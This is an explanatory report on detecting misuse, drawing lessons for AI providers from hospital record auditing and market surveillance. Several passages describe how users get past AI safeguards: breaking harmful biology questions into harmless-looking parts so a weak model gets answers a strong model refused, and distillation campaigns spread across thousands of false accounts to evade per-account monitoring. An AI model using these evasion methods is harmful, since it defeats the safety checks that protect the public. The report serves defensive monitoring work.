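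Timing also causes false alarms. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Fabbri gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient but writes the note 24 hours later. If the software checks the access that evening, it may find no reason for it, because the note won't appear until the next day. A hospital can avoid this by waiting a day or two before it raises an alert, but waiting also delays alerts about real snooping.

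Fabbri later founded Maize Analytics to sell this kind of auditing. A slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) advertises that the product filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. That would leave 45,000 to 225,000 accesses in a week like Michigan's. The slide also mentions ranking accesses by how suspicious they are, which a hospital would need with so many left.

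### Whether the method would catch a snooper

The method must explain legitimate accesses and also leave improper ones unexplained. Fabbri and LeFevre had no confirmed cases of snooping to test this on, so they created a fake log the same size as the real one by pairing users and patients at random, and checked how many of the fake accesses the templates explained.

They reported "precision", meaning the share of explained accesses that were real, which is different from the precision of alerts. It was about 93% for first accesses when they used working groups with appointments, visits and documents. It fell to 66% when they added laboratory, medication and radiology orders, which explained more of the real accesses but also more of the fake ones. At 66%, the templates explain about one fake access for every two real ones.

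Real snooping is probably harder to detect than these random pairings, because a user and a patient picked at random in a hospital with thousands of staff usually have no connection, while a snooper often chooses someone nearby. Suppose a nurse opens the file of a colleague being treated on the nurse's own ward. The colleague has an appointment with a doctor in the nurse's working group, so the method finds a reason for the access and raises no alert. The method might have done better for the Finnish nurse in *I v. Finland*, who worked in the eye clinic but was treated in a different one.

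Counting an earlier access as a reason for a later one can also hide misuse. If an employee opens an ex-wife's file and nobody investigates, every later access counts as explained. People who snoop on someone they know may well return to see the next test result. A hospital could count a repeat access as explained only if the first one had its own reason. The list of unexplained accesses would be longer, but it would show reviewers how often the employee returned.

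Combining the method with fixed rules would also help. The co-worker rule would still flag the nurse who opened a colleague's file, even if the software found a reason for the access. A reviewer could then check whether the nurse had taken part in the colleague's care, instead of accepting a shared ward as proof.

### Models that learn from past cases

A hospital can also train a model on examples of proper and improper accesses. Boxwala and colleagues did this in 2011, using labels from security officers at the participating hospitals. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each feature of an access and combines the weighted features into a probability of misuse. The features included whether the employee had a clinical job, whether the patient had visited recently and whether the two had the same surname. A follow-up the same year added rules and a method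 for grouping similar cases.

*Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) built on this work using the follow-up's data, which came from a real log of 34.1 million accesses at two Boston hospitals over six months in 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of the accesses, and about one in eight of those was a violation. Labelling was slow because an officer might have to telephone people, interview the employee's supervisor and search several computer systems.

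Collaborative filtering is the technique that film services use to predict what a viewer will like from the ratings of similar viewers. Here, the model predicts how likely an access is to be improper from what it has learned about similar employees and similar patients. The score is f(w·φ + γ + δ + α·β + μ):

- φ stands for the features of the access, and w for their weights.
- γ and δ are starting levels of suspicion for the employee and the patient.
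- α·β adjusts the score for that combination of employee and patient.
- μ is a constant, and f turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The α·β term is useful because some combinations of user and patient are much more suspicious than either alone. In the Boston data, accesses by one group of clinical staff were mostly appropriate, except when the patient was a prominent person who had recently been in hospital. Records of patients who had been dead for more than a year were especially likely to be accessed improperly.

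Menon and colleagues measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen legitimate access. Logistic regression did so about 97% of the time, and collaborative filtering with the extra features about 99%. When the models were set to catch nearly all the violations, collaborative filtering's false positive rate was less than a quarter of logistic regression's.

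These figures don't show whether the model could find the one improper access of an otherwise honest employee. The security officers had picked out suspicious employees and then labelled a sample of each one's accesses, so all of an employee's accesses had the same label. A model could therefore score well by recognising the kind of employee who had been in trouble. Menon and colleagues removed the employees' identities to reduce this problem, but kept the groups they belonged to.

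There is better evidence that such models can be useful in practice. Near the end of the original study, the hospitals investigated employees based on the first model's predictions. One employee faced dismissal, and others received warnings and training. The hospitals also found that some staff did not know the policy forbade opening a relative's file, and ran a campaign to explain the rules.

AI providers can learn from how the Boston officers labelled their cases. Suppose a provider bans an account for fraud and labels all 500 of the account's requests as misuse, although 480 were harmless questions. A classifier trained on those labels may learn to flag harmless questions from similar customers. Reviewers should label only the requests that broke the policy as misuse.

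#### Later studies on real and synthetic logs

In *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy in Electronic Patient Record*, Boddy, Hurst and colleagues (2019) used a real log of 1,007,727 entries, collected over 18 months at a specialist hospital in Liverpool, with no labels showing which entries were misuse. Their software scored how unusual each entry's user, patient, device and sequence of screens were, and averaged the four scores. A score near 1 was normal, and they chose to flag anything above 2. This produced 145 alerts, few enough for one reviewer to manage, but the researchers did not report that any of them was misuse.

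The scores of the top alert show why it may not have been. The user, patient and device all scored between 1.05 and 1.09, close to normal, while the sequence of screens scored 13.3. The four scores averaged 4.1, so the software flagged the entry almost entirely because of a rare combination of screens. An employee who looks up a neighbour's test results can use the same screens as everyone else, and would then get a normal score.

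*Securing electronic health records against insider-threats* (Hurst, Tekinerdogan and colleagues, 2022) also used a real log from a UK hospital and reported 99% accuracy. The labels came from an earlier outlier detector of this kind, and the researchers confirmed them only in conversation. The accuracy figure therefore mainly measures how well the new program reproduces the earlier detector's output.

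Other recent studies use synthetic, computer-generated logs. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, explains that hospitals can seldom share real ones because of privacy and liability. Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, started with 2,000 entries for 50 invented users and expanded them to 10,500. They planted anomalies such as employees working in unrelated departments or opening far more records than usual. Their model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 out of 1. But the planted anomalies were conspicuous, and a real snooper may open only one record during a normal shift.

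Hoang's study has a similar weakness, since the planted anomalies followed the same definitions as the rules meant to catch them. Its results are also unclear, because the rules caught every anomaly in the smaller of its two datasets according to the abstract, but none according to the results section. Synthetic logs are useful for checking that software runs properly and detects obvious patterns. To find out whether a system catches snooping, a hospital needs real accesses that somebody has investigated.

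### What could replace the appointment book in AI

Explanation-based auditing depends on an organisation recording the reasons for access in its own database. A project summary on the research website CPS-VO describes this as the method's main hypothesis. Hospitals record these reasons fairly well because they need records of appointments and orders to operate. An AI provider usually has no equivalent records, so it would need some other record that connects a user to a purpose.

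| Record | Example | What it can explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use | A developer says at sign-up that an app answers questions about furniture deliveries | The app's ordinary requests | The customer can write anything |
| Verified profession | The provider confirms that a user works in network security | Why the user asks about security weaknesses | Does not show whether this particular target is allowed |
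| Project ticket | A manager assigns a task to an employee in the company's work-tracking system | Why the employee needed certain data or tools that day | Exists only where an organisation keeps such records |

A record is good evidence of a legitimate reason if it exists before the request, comes from someone other than the user, and is specific enough to rule some requests out. A project ticket can meet all three conditions. A developer's declared use usually meets only the first, but it can still reveal requests that don't fit it. If a furniture app starts sending requests for help writing malware, the developer may have lied about its use or a thief may have stolen the API key.

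#### Staff and vetted customers

The method should transfer best to checking access by an organisation's own staff. Suppose an AI provider's support employee opens a customer's stored conversation. The software can follow links from the conversation to the customer, from the customer to an open support ticket, and from the ticket to the employee assigned to it. If no ticket leads to that employee, a reviewer should look at the access. A company that gives its staff an AI model can make the same check when an employee asks the model to search a client's files.

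Flagging accesses that have no evident reason could also work for vetted customers, if the log records their approved work in enough detail. An entry such as "works in network security" would excuse an attack on any network. A better record would list the client, the network addresses and the dates of the work. If a client has hired a firm to test its network from 1 to 14 November, a request from the firm about that network on 20 November has no evident reason, unless somebody has extended the job.

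The Michigan results suggest that honest users would trigger alerts, as the drip nurses did, because projects change and customers may forget to update the record. Making approvals easy to update would reduce these false alarms, but the client should confirm any new target or date. Otherwise, a user planning misuse could add the target first. The provider should also not treat a user's earlier requests as a reason for the next one, since that would excuse anyone whose first misuse went unnoticed.

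#### The general public

The method largely fails for the general public, because most people have no record of why they use an AI model and don't need one. Someone who asks how a poison works might be a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner. Suppose users with a recorded purpose send 2% of all requests. Even if the provider could explain all of those, the other 98% would remain unexplained, and nearly all would be legitimate.

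Asking every user to type a reason wouldn't help much. Fabbri and LeFevre rejected this even for doctors, because entering a reason for each record is a heavy burden. Someone planning a poisoning could also claim to be researching a novel, and an AI provider has nothing like a hospital's appointment records to check the claim against.

A provider that serves the public can still use reasons in a more limited way, as the 2018 study of hospital rules did. It can use a classifier to flag requests that look dangerous, then check whether the account has a recorded reason for making them. A verified toxicologist's question about poisons could then move down the review queue, though a reviewer should still see it if the wording suggests a plan to hurt someone. A request that conflicts with the account's declared use could move up. The provider should not count a missing reason against a member of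 the public, since almost nobody has one on record.

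## Detecting misuse spread over many requests, orders or accounts

Fixed rules and explanation-based auditing check one access at a time, so they miss misuse that shows only in a sequence of events. Because market manipulation usually takes several orders, financial firms have had to build alerts that cover whole sequences. AI providers need such alerts too, since a customer can spread a harmful project over many requests, and an organisation can spread its requests over thousands of accounts.

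### How a spoofing alert works

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. Suppose the most that anyone is offering to pay for a share is £10.00, and a trader with 2,000 shares to sell hopes to get more. The log might show four events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:01.0 | The trader offers to sell 2,000 shares at £10.03 |
| 10:00:03.0 | The trader places an order to buy 40,000 shares at £9.99 |
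| 10:00:05.5 | Somebody else buys the 2,000 shares at £10.03 |
| 10:00:06.1 | The trader cancels the order to buy 40,000 shares |

The order for 40,000 shares probably won't trade, because other buyers are offering more. But everyone can see it, and some people will take it as a sign that the price is about to rise. One of them pays £10.03. The trader makes £60 more than by selling at £10.00, a small gain that adds up over hundreds of attempts.

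Each event is ordinary alone. The software finds the sequence by first grouping orders by trader and share. For each sale, it searches for a large buy order that was open at the same time and that the trader cancelled soon afterwards. For each purchase, it searches for a large sell order that meets the same conditions. It raises an alert if the sequence passes every threshold. Firms choose their own thresholds, and the ones below are invented. Suppose the trader repeated the sequence four times that day.

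| Setting | Threshold | This trader | If the firm loosens it | If the firm tightens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cancelled order compared with the trade | At least 10 times | 20 times | At 3 times, the alert catches smaller misleading orders, but also many honest ones | At 30 times, it misses this trader |
| Time from the trade to the cancellation | At most 2 seconds | 0.6 seconds | At 60 seconds, it catches people who cancel by hand, but also honest traders reacting to news | At 0.5 seconds, it misses this trader |
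| Repeats in one day | At least 3 | 4 | At 1, it catches a first attempt, but also many coincidences | At 5, it misses this trader |

An alert requires all three settings to be met, so a single setting that is too tight is enough to miss the case. A firm that loosens one setting can tighten another to limit the number of alerts. For example, it can include smaller orders only when the trader repeats the sequence ten times.

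A reviewer then looks for an innocent explanation. A market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, normally cancels and replaces its orders after each trade. The reviewer can check whether this trader's large orders ever trade, and whether the trader cancels them as quickly when it has nothing to sell. If neither is true, the case against the trader is much stronger.

### Gaps that the UK regulator found

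In *Market Watch 69*, the FCA reported that some firms left some of their orders unmonitored, including cancelled and amended ones. In the example, such a firm would have seen only an unremarkable sale of 2,000 shares. Amending an order can have almost the same effect as cancelling it, since cutting it from 40,000 shares to 100 withdraws nearly all of it.

Some firms also used one threshold for every kind of investment. A price move of 3% in a day might be routine for a small company's shares and extraordinary for a government bond. An alert set at 3% for both will miss suspicious bond trades, while one set low enough for bonds will give reviewers too many alerts about small companies. AI providers can make the same mistake if they use one threshold for all accounts, because a thousand requests a day is normal for a developer's app but strange for one person's chat account.

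Detecting insider dealing requires a much longer time window than detecting spoofing. Suppose two companies negotiate a takeover for six weeks, and an employee's friend buys shares ten days before the announcement. When the news comes out and the price jumps, the software lists every client who bought during the lookback period, the stretch of time before the announcement that the alert covers. The FCA found a small number of firms with a lookback period of only 24 hours, which would miss the friend. A six-week period would include the friend along with many honest buyers, so the firm also needs to rank the purchases, for example by comparing each with the client's usual trading. A client who normally spends £2,000 and now spends £50,000 would rank near the top.

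Even when the alert worked, some firms escalated it only if they found an obvious link between the client and either the company or the source of the inside information. The FCA says the lack of a link is not necessarily enough to close an alert. A broker has no record of its clients' friendships, so it will often find no link even when one exists.

### What one firm cannot see

Suppose the employee in the takeover tips off four friends, each with a different broker. Each broker sees only one well-timed purchase, which could be luck. A regulator that hears from all four brokers sees four such purchases before the same announcement, and can look for what the buyers have in common. A broker therefore has good reason to report a suspicious purchase even if it can't explain how the client knew.

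Spoofers can also split their orders between brokers, a pattern that US regulators can look for in CAT. A single exchange may miss it, because it may not know which client placed each order and its records don't cover other exchanges.

### Why harmless-looking requests can add up to misuse

Unlike spoofing, which follows a few known patterns and can be over in seconds, a harmful project that uses AI can take many forms and last for months. Its steps are often things honest people do every day. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

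Sometimes the log lacks the fact that would show misuse. The operator of the fake dating apps that Anthropic shut out used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app. The misuse was telling customers that everyone they were paying to talk to was human, and no single exchange revealed that. An investigator had to compare the requests with the app's advertising, much as a broker has to compare a purchase with a later announcement.

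### Detectors that follow a user's history

Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise a harmful project from its parts. They needed questions for which an offender would want a powerful model, so they generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that weak models usually got wrong, that safety-trained models refused to answer, and to which several strong models without such strict training gave the same answer. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

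They then used a weak model to divide each biology question into smaller, harmless-looking ones for a strong model to answer. When asked the original questions directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly, mostly because it refused. Using the answers to the smaller questions, the weak model answered about half of the original questions correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

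Brown and colleagues measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a part of a harmful question than to a part of a permitted one. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training it on examples of these divided questions raised the figure to 76%.

They next had the detector judge users instead of single requests. It kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history and considered them together. With a larger model as the judge, the score rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for users. With the trained version of Llama Guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so a longer history helps most when the model is good at relating requests to one another. Keeping the most suspicious requests also worked better than keeping the latest ones, because newer requests can displace an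 important early one.

False positives still rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history. The researchers also built these histories by drawing requests at random from their test set, and real customers' histories are more varied. The results are good evidence that checking a user's history helps detect misuse, but they don't predict how many honest customers a provider would flag.

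#### Keeping a tally of what the user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a different way to use history. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads the AI's answers and marks which components they supplied. The system adds new components to the user's tally and raises an alert when the tally covers a chosen share of the list. Harmless sessions and repeated components add nothing to the tally, so a long history doesn't dilute the evidence.

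They compared this tally with two other detectors on 336 test scenarios:

| What the detector judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96% | 45% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 95% | 72% |
| The tally of components | About 95% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, whatever the method. The last two detectors differ by only three percentage points, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. That is weak evidence that a tally works better than a selection of messages. Precision would be much lower in real use, where attackers are far rarer than in this test.

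A practical advantage of a tally is that the reviewer can see why the alert appeared, for example "six of eight components of a phishing kit". But many of those components, such as a login page and software that sends email, are also used in ordinary websites, so the reviewer still has to work out what the user was building. Like a spoofing rule, a tally also covers only the patterns that somebody has written down. Isak and Dressman tested just two, phishing and a homemade incendiary weapon.

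#### Alerts that come too early

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) examines both whether and when detectors raise an alert. The study used about 6,200 computer-generated transcripts of AI agents at work, some of which showed a user dividing a harmful task into steps. Each detector was set to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. A detector that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the divided tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%.

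The researchers counted an alert as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. The detector that caught 96% gave a well-timed alert in only 17% of cases, and the best detector on this measure did so in 50%. Nearly all the other alerts came too early, often during preparation that caused no direct harm.

An early alert is a serious problem for a system that stops the agent automatically, because it may interrupt legitimate work. It matters less in a review after the event, because the reviewer can read what happened next. The alert should come with the whole conversation, because a reviewer who sees only the preparation may close the alert. The provider should also score the conversation again if the user continues it.

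Many detectors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these alerts as errors when the agent never did anything harmful. But a refused request can help a provider identify dangerous users, especially if the same user tries again.

Allowing false alerts on up to 10% of harmless conversations is far too high a limit for a large service. With a million harmless conversations a day, that could mean 100,000 false alerts. All three studies also assume that the provider knows which requests came from the same user, which may not be true when a user has several accounts.

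### Campaigns that use thousands of accounts

The largest groups of coordinated accounts in AI providers' 2026 reports belonged to campaigns to copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own models, but providers forbid competitors from distilling theirs without permission. A competitor needs a very large number of answers, so it spreads its requests over many false accounts.

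Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, from about 24,000 false accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven companies. It gave totals for five of them:

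| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

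Counting requests per account would have exposed only some of these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, an average of about 850 per account. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is normal for one person using a chatbot.

Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in how the public sees them. But in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the campaigns had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

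#### The signals that linked the accounts

Anthropic names several signals that helped it connect accounts to one another or to a particular company:

- **Payment:** accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods.
- **Timing:** those accounts also sent requests in a coordinated pattern, as if somebody were sharing out the work between them. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans.
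- **Connection:** network addresses and other technical details of the requests pointed to the same operators. In Moonshot's case, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **Content:** hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability.

One of those prompts, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, would look harmless in any single account. Every signal in the list can also have an innocent cause. Employees of one company may share a credit card, an office network and a standard prompt, and their software may send requests at the same minute every night. A provider needs several signals that agree, and should check whether the accounts belong to a real business before closing them.

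Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a campaign of this size. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so that it can act against all of them together.

#### What the requests alone can reveal

When payment and connection details are missing or false, the provider has only the requests to examine. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much requests reveal by inserting simulated campaigns to copy a model, each using 50 accounts, into real chat logs. Each week, software searched for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction and compared them with groups of ordinary users from earlier weeks.

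On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside for testing, the software caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, detectors that judged each account separately caught almost none. The groups the software flagged were almost all false accounts, but they contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign, so a reviewer would have had to find the rest.

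However, the campaigns were unrealistically easy to spot, because false accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive enough without raising too many false alarms. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 false ones would make up only 0.05%.

Software can also flag honest users who work in groups. When Khilar simulated customers testing a model's mathematics from three or ten accounts, the software flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged copying. Reviewers can't tell from requests alone whether a group is evaluating a model before buying access or collecting answers to train a rival model.

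According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training. Because the requests came from real people with real tasks, they could look the same as anyone else's. Khilar concludes that such a campaign may be undetectable from the requests alone.

Combining the two kinds of evidence works much better. When Khilar gave the software 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if payment records had already linked them, the software found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. The test used thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider would not know, so performance in practice would be lower. The result still suggests that investigators can start with accounts that share a card or a network, then search for others with similar requests.

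### No shared trail between AI providers

A provider that links all of an offender's accounts may still see only part of the misuse. The dating-app operator used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures, so each log held only one part of the operation. AI has no equivalent of CAT to join these logs, and an account number from one provider doesn't identify the customer at another.

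Providers can partly make up for this by sharing signals. If one finds a card or network address that hundreds of false accounts have used, another can search its own log for it. Anthropic says that evidence from industry partners helped it attribute some of the copying campaigns, and it told the other companies in the dating-app case what it had found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also exchange information about model copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the Forum includes no startups or smaller companies. An offender banned by the large providers can move to one that never received the warning.

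#### The privacy objection

A shared warning can harm someone who did nothing wrong. The owner of a stolen credit card could lose access to several AI services at once, without knowing which company made the mistake or where to appeal. Network addresses are even weaker identifiers, because thousands of people at a university or on a mobile network may share one address. Sharing conversations would be worse, since they can contain medical, legal or business secrets, including those of people who never used the service.

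Providers can reduce these risks by sharing technical details, and sharing conversations only when there is a specific need. Each warning should give the type of misuse, the strength of the evidence and an expiry date. The company that receives it should check its own log and close an account only if it finds misuse there.

#### The competition objection

Competition law restricts what rival AI providers may agree with one another. A shared list of banned customers could become a boycott. Large providers could use it to shut out a startup that was only comparing their models, and Khilar's results show how easily software can mistake such testing for copying. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the opposite concern, that companies avoid useful cooperation because they fear an investigation. Companies can ask US regulators for advice in advance,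 but according to Just Security an answer often takes months, and a campaign may have finished by then.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let companies share more information about threats. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says companies could exchange threat information and help each other with risks such as theft, distillation and adversaries using American models as weapons. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, and companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. The one-pager's examples concern national security, so it is unclear whether the bill would protect a company that warns others about a romance scam.

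Financial markets avoid much of this difficulty because brokers report their suspicions to a regulator instead of to one another. The regulator can combine reports from competing firms without telling any of them who the others' clients are. In July 2025, the US government proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats, under the Department of Homeland Security. An official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute.

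## Handling false alarms when reviewers are few

Suppose an AI provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who misuse the service. Its detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it flags 99 of the 100 misusers along with 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent customers. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are correct, a precision of about 1%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 1,680 hours to check them all, and only about 17 of those hours would go to real misuse.

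The low base rate causes this result, as the formula for precision shows:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

When misuse is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the last few points of recall:

| Recall | False positive rate | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
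| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,000 innocent accounts.

A second stage of review is often easier to build than such an accurate detector. Suppose the provider runs a slower, more careful check on only the 10,098 flagged accounts, and this check correctly flags 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent accounts. That leaves 89 misusers and 500 innocent accounts. Precision rises to about 15%, but the provider now misses 11 misusers instead of one.

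The second stage helps this much only if it uses evidence that the first did not, such as the whole conversation or the account's payment history. If both stages rely on the same alarming words, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

A detector's precision can fall sharply outside a test. If half of Isak and Dressman's test scenarios were attacks, their tally of attack components had a false positive rate of about 4%. On the service above, the tally would flag 75 misusers and nearly 40,000 innocent accounts, so its precision would be about 0.2%, compared with 95% in the test. A provider choosing a detector should ask for the detector's false positive rate on ordinary traffic and use it to calculate precision at the provider's own base rate of misuse.

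### How many alerts hospitals and banks get

Hospital rules flag a smaller share of use than the detector in the example, but still produce more alerts than reviewers can read. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used logs from 56 working days at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which averaged about 192,000 accesses a day, counting each pairing of an employee and a patient once. Rules that flagged employees who shared a surname, department, address or neighbourhood with the patient produced about 461 alerts a day, or about one for every 400 accesses. The researchers modelled an auditor with time for 30, 50 or 70 reviews a day. With time for 50, the auditor could check about 11% of the alerts, leaving more than 400 unread each day.

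The load depends heavily on what the hospital counts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) puts the same hospital's load at about 1.8 million accesses and more than 30,000 alerts per working day. An employee who opens five screens of one file may add five accesses to one total but only a single access to the other, which could explain part of the gap. Before comparing its alerts with another organisation's, a hospital or AI provider should check that both organisations count the same thing.

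Large banks can get thousands of alerts a day. Informa Connect's *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019) reports the results of a survey of large banks by the accounting firm PwC. Over 12 months, 17 banks raised more than 40 million alerts about trades and staff messages, and reviewers looked at every one. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the banks raised 11 million of these alerts and sent regulators one suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) for about every 12,000.

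That ratio probably makes trade surveillance look worse than it is, because most of the alerts may have been about messages. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), which a software vendor co-sponsored, a global bank estimated that a bank like itself might get 650,000 alerts a year from emails and chats, and a tenth as many from trades. If the 17 banks had the same mix, and all their STORs came from trade alerts, there was one STOR for roughly every 1,100 trade alerts. PwC also left out STORs that began with a suspicion on the trading desk.

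The number of suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) a firm files does not measure how much abuse its alerts found. *Governance of Market Abuse Surveillance Controls* (2021), from AFME, a trade body for European banks, describes two ways firms interpret "reasonable suspicion". Some report early and send more evidence later, while others wait until they have investigated in detail. Two banks with identical alerts could therefore have very different ratios of alerts to STORs.

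The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing. The total for 2024 was 4,528, according to A-Team Insight's *ACA Insights from FCA 2024 STORS Report (Insider Dealing Dominates)*. Without the number of alerts behind each total, it is unclear whether firms saw less suspicious trading or missed more of it.

Regulators also discard most of their own alerts. In the second half of 2013, the Australian markets regulator, ASIC, produced 19,255 trading alerts, made 102 inquiries and referred 31 matters for investigation (ASIC, 2014). In the next six months, it produced 17,091 alerts, made 122 inquiries and referred 21 matters (ASIC, 2014). Over the year, there was about one inquiry for every 160 alerts and one referral for every 700, although some referrals may have started with a tip-off. The figures are old, but ASIC does not sell surveillance software, so it had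 no commercial interest in them.

#### What vendors mean by a false positive rate

Eventus (2025), which sells trade surveillance software, commissioned a survey of 20 banks and brokers. More than 70% reported false positive rates above 25%. A head of trade surveillance at a global bank told 1LoD that the industry was still trying "to go from 99% false positives to 95%". The survey result sounds much milder, but the two are compatible because a 99% rate is also above 25%.

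Both seem to use "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that turn out to be false. A bank can have a rate of 99% in this sense while flagging well under 1% of innocent activity.

Cutting false alarms from 99% of alerts to 95% reduces the number of alerts reviewers read for each real case from 100 to 20. That saves four-fifths of the work if the system still catches as many real cases, although the head of surveillance doubted that the improvement would be worth much.

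#### How much time each alert gets

In 1LoD's survey, 60% of firms had at most 20 people reviewing trade alerts each day, and 80% had at most 20 reviewing alerts about written messages. Suppose a bank has 20 reviewers for each type of alert and the alert volumes that the global bank estimated. Over 220 working days, a reviewer would have about half an hour for each trade alert but only three minutes for each message alert. 1LoD concludes that banks rely heavily on filtering or sampling to keep the number of message alerts manageable.

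### Random checks against people who plan around them

If the hospital always reviews the most serious type of alert first, an employee who works out the order can choose a kind of misuse that triggers only alerts reviewers never reach. Audit games are mathematical models of this problem. The auditor first commits to a policy, such as randomly checking 15% of one type of alert and 10% of another. The would-be violator knows the percentages but not which alerts the auditor will pick, and then chooses the most rewarding kind of misuse, or none.

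Under the auditor's policy, the total time needed to check all types of alert can't exceed the reviewers' working time. The time needed for each type is the number of alerts multiplied by the share to be checked and by the time one check takes.

The violator's choice depends on the chance of a review, p:

expected payoff = (1 − p) × gain if nobody checks − p × loss if somebody does

Yan and colleagues worked with an expert to assign points to the gains and losses for each type of alert. The table applies the formula to four of their seven types, using average daily volumes and a budget of 50 reviews. The last two columns are simplified calculations from their figures.

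| Type of alert | Alerts a day | Gain | Loss | Payoff if the auditor checks 11% of every type | Share to check so that no type pays better than another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same surname | 197 | 400 | 2,000 | 140 | 10.9% |
| Lives within half a mile | 140 | 450 | 2,500 | 130 | 10.6% |
| Same address | 11 | 600 | 2,500 | 264 | 14.9% |
| All three | 43 | 800 | 6,000 | 62 | 9.7% |

If the auditor checks every type of alert equally, a violator gains most by opening the record of someone at the same address. Moving a few reviews to that type reduces the payoff of the violator's best option from 264 to about 138, without any extra work. With about 72 reviews a day, the auditor could reduce the payoff of every type to zero. By this calculation, checking about a sixth of the alerts would be enough to deter a violator who reasons this way.

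Reviewers also need a plan for days when one type of alert is unusually common. In the 2018 version, Yan and colleagues had the auditor randomize the order in which reviewers handle alert types and limit the time spent on each type. The limit stops a flood of surname alerts from using up the whole day.

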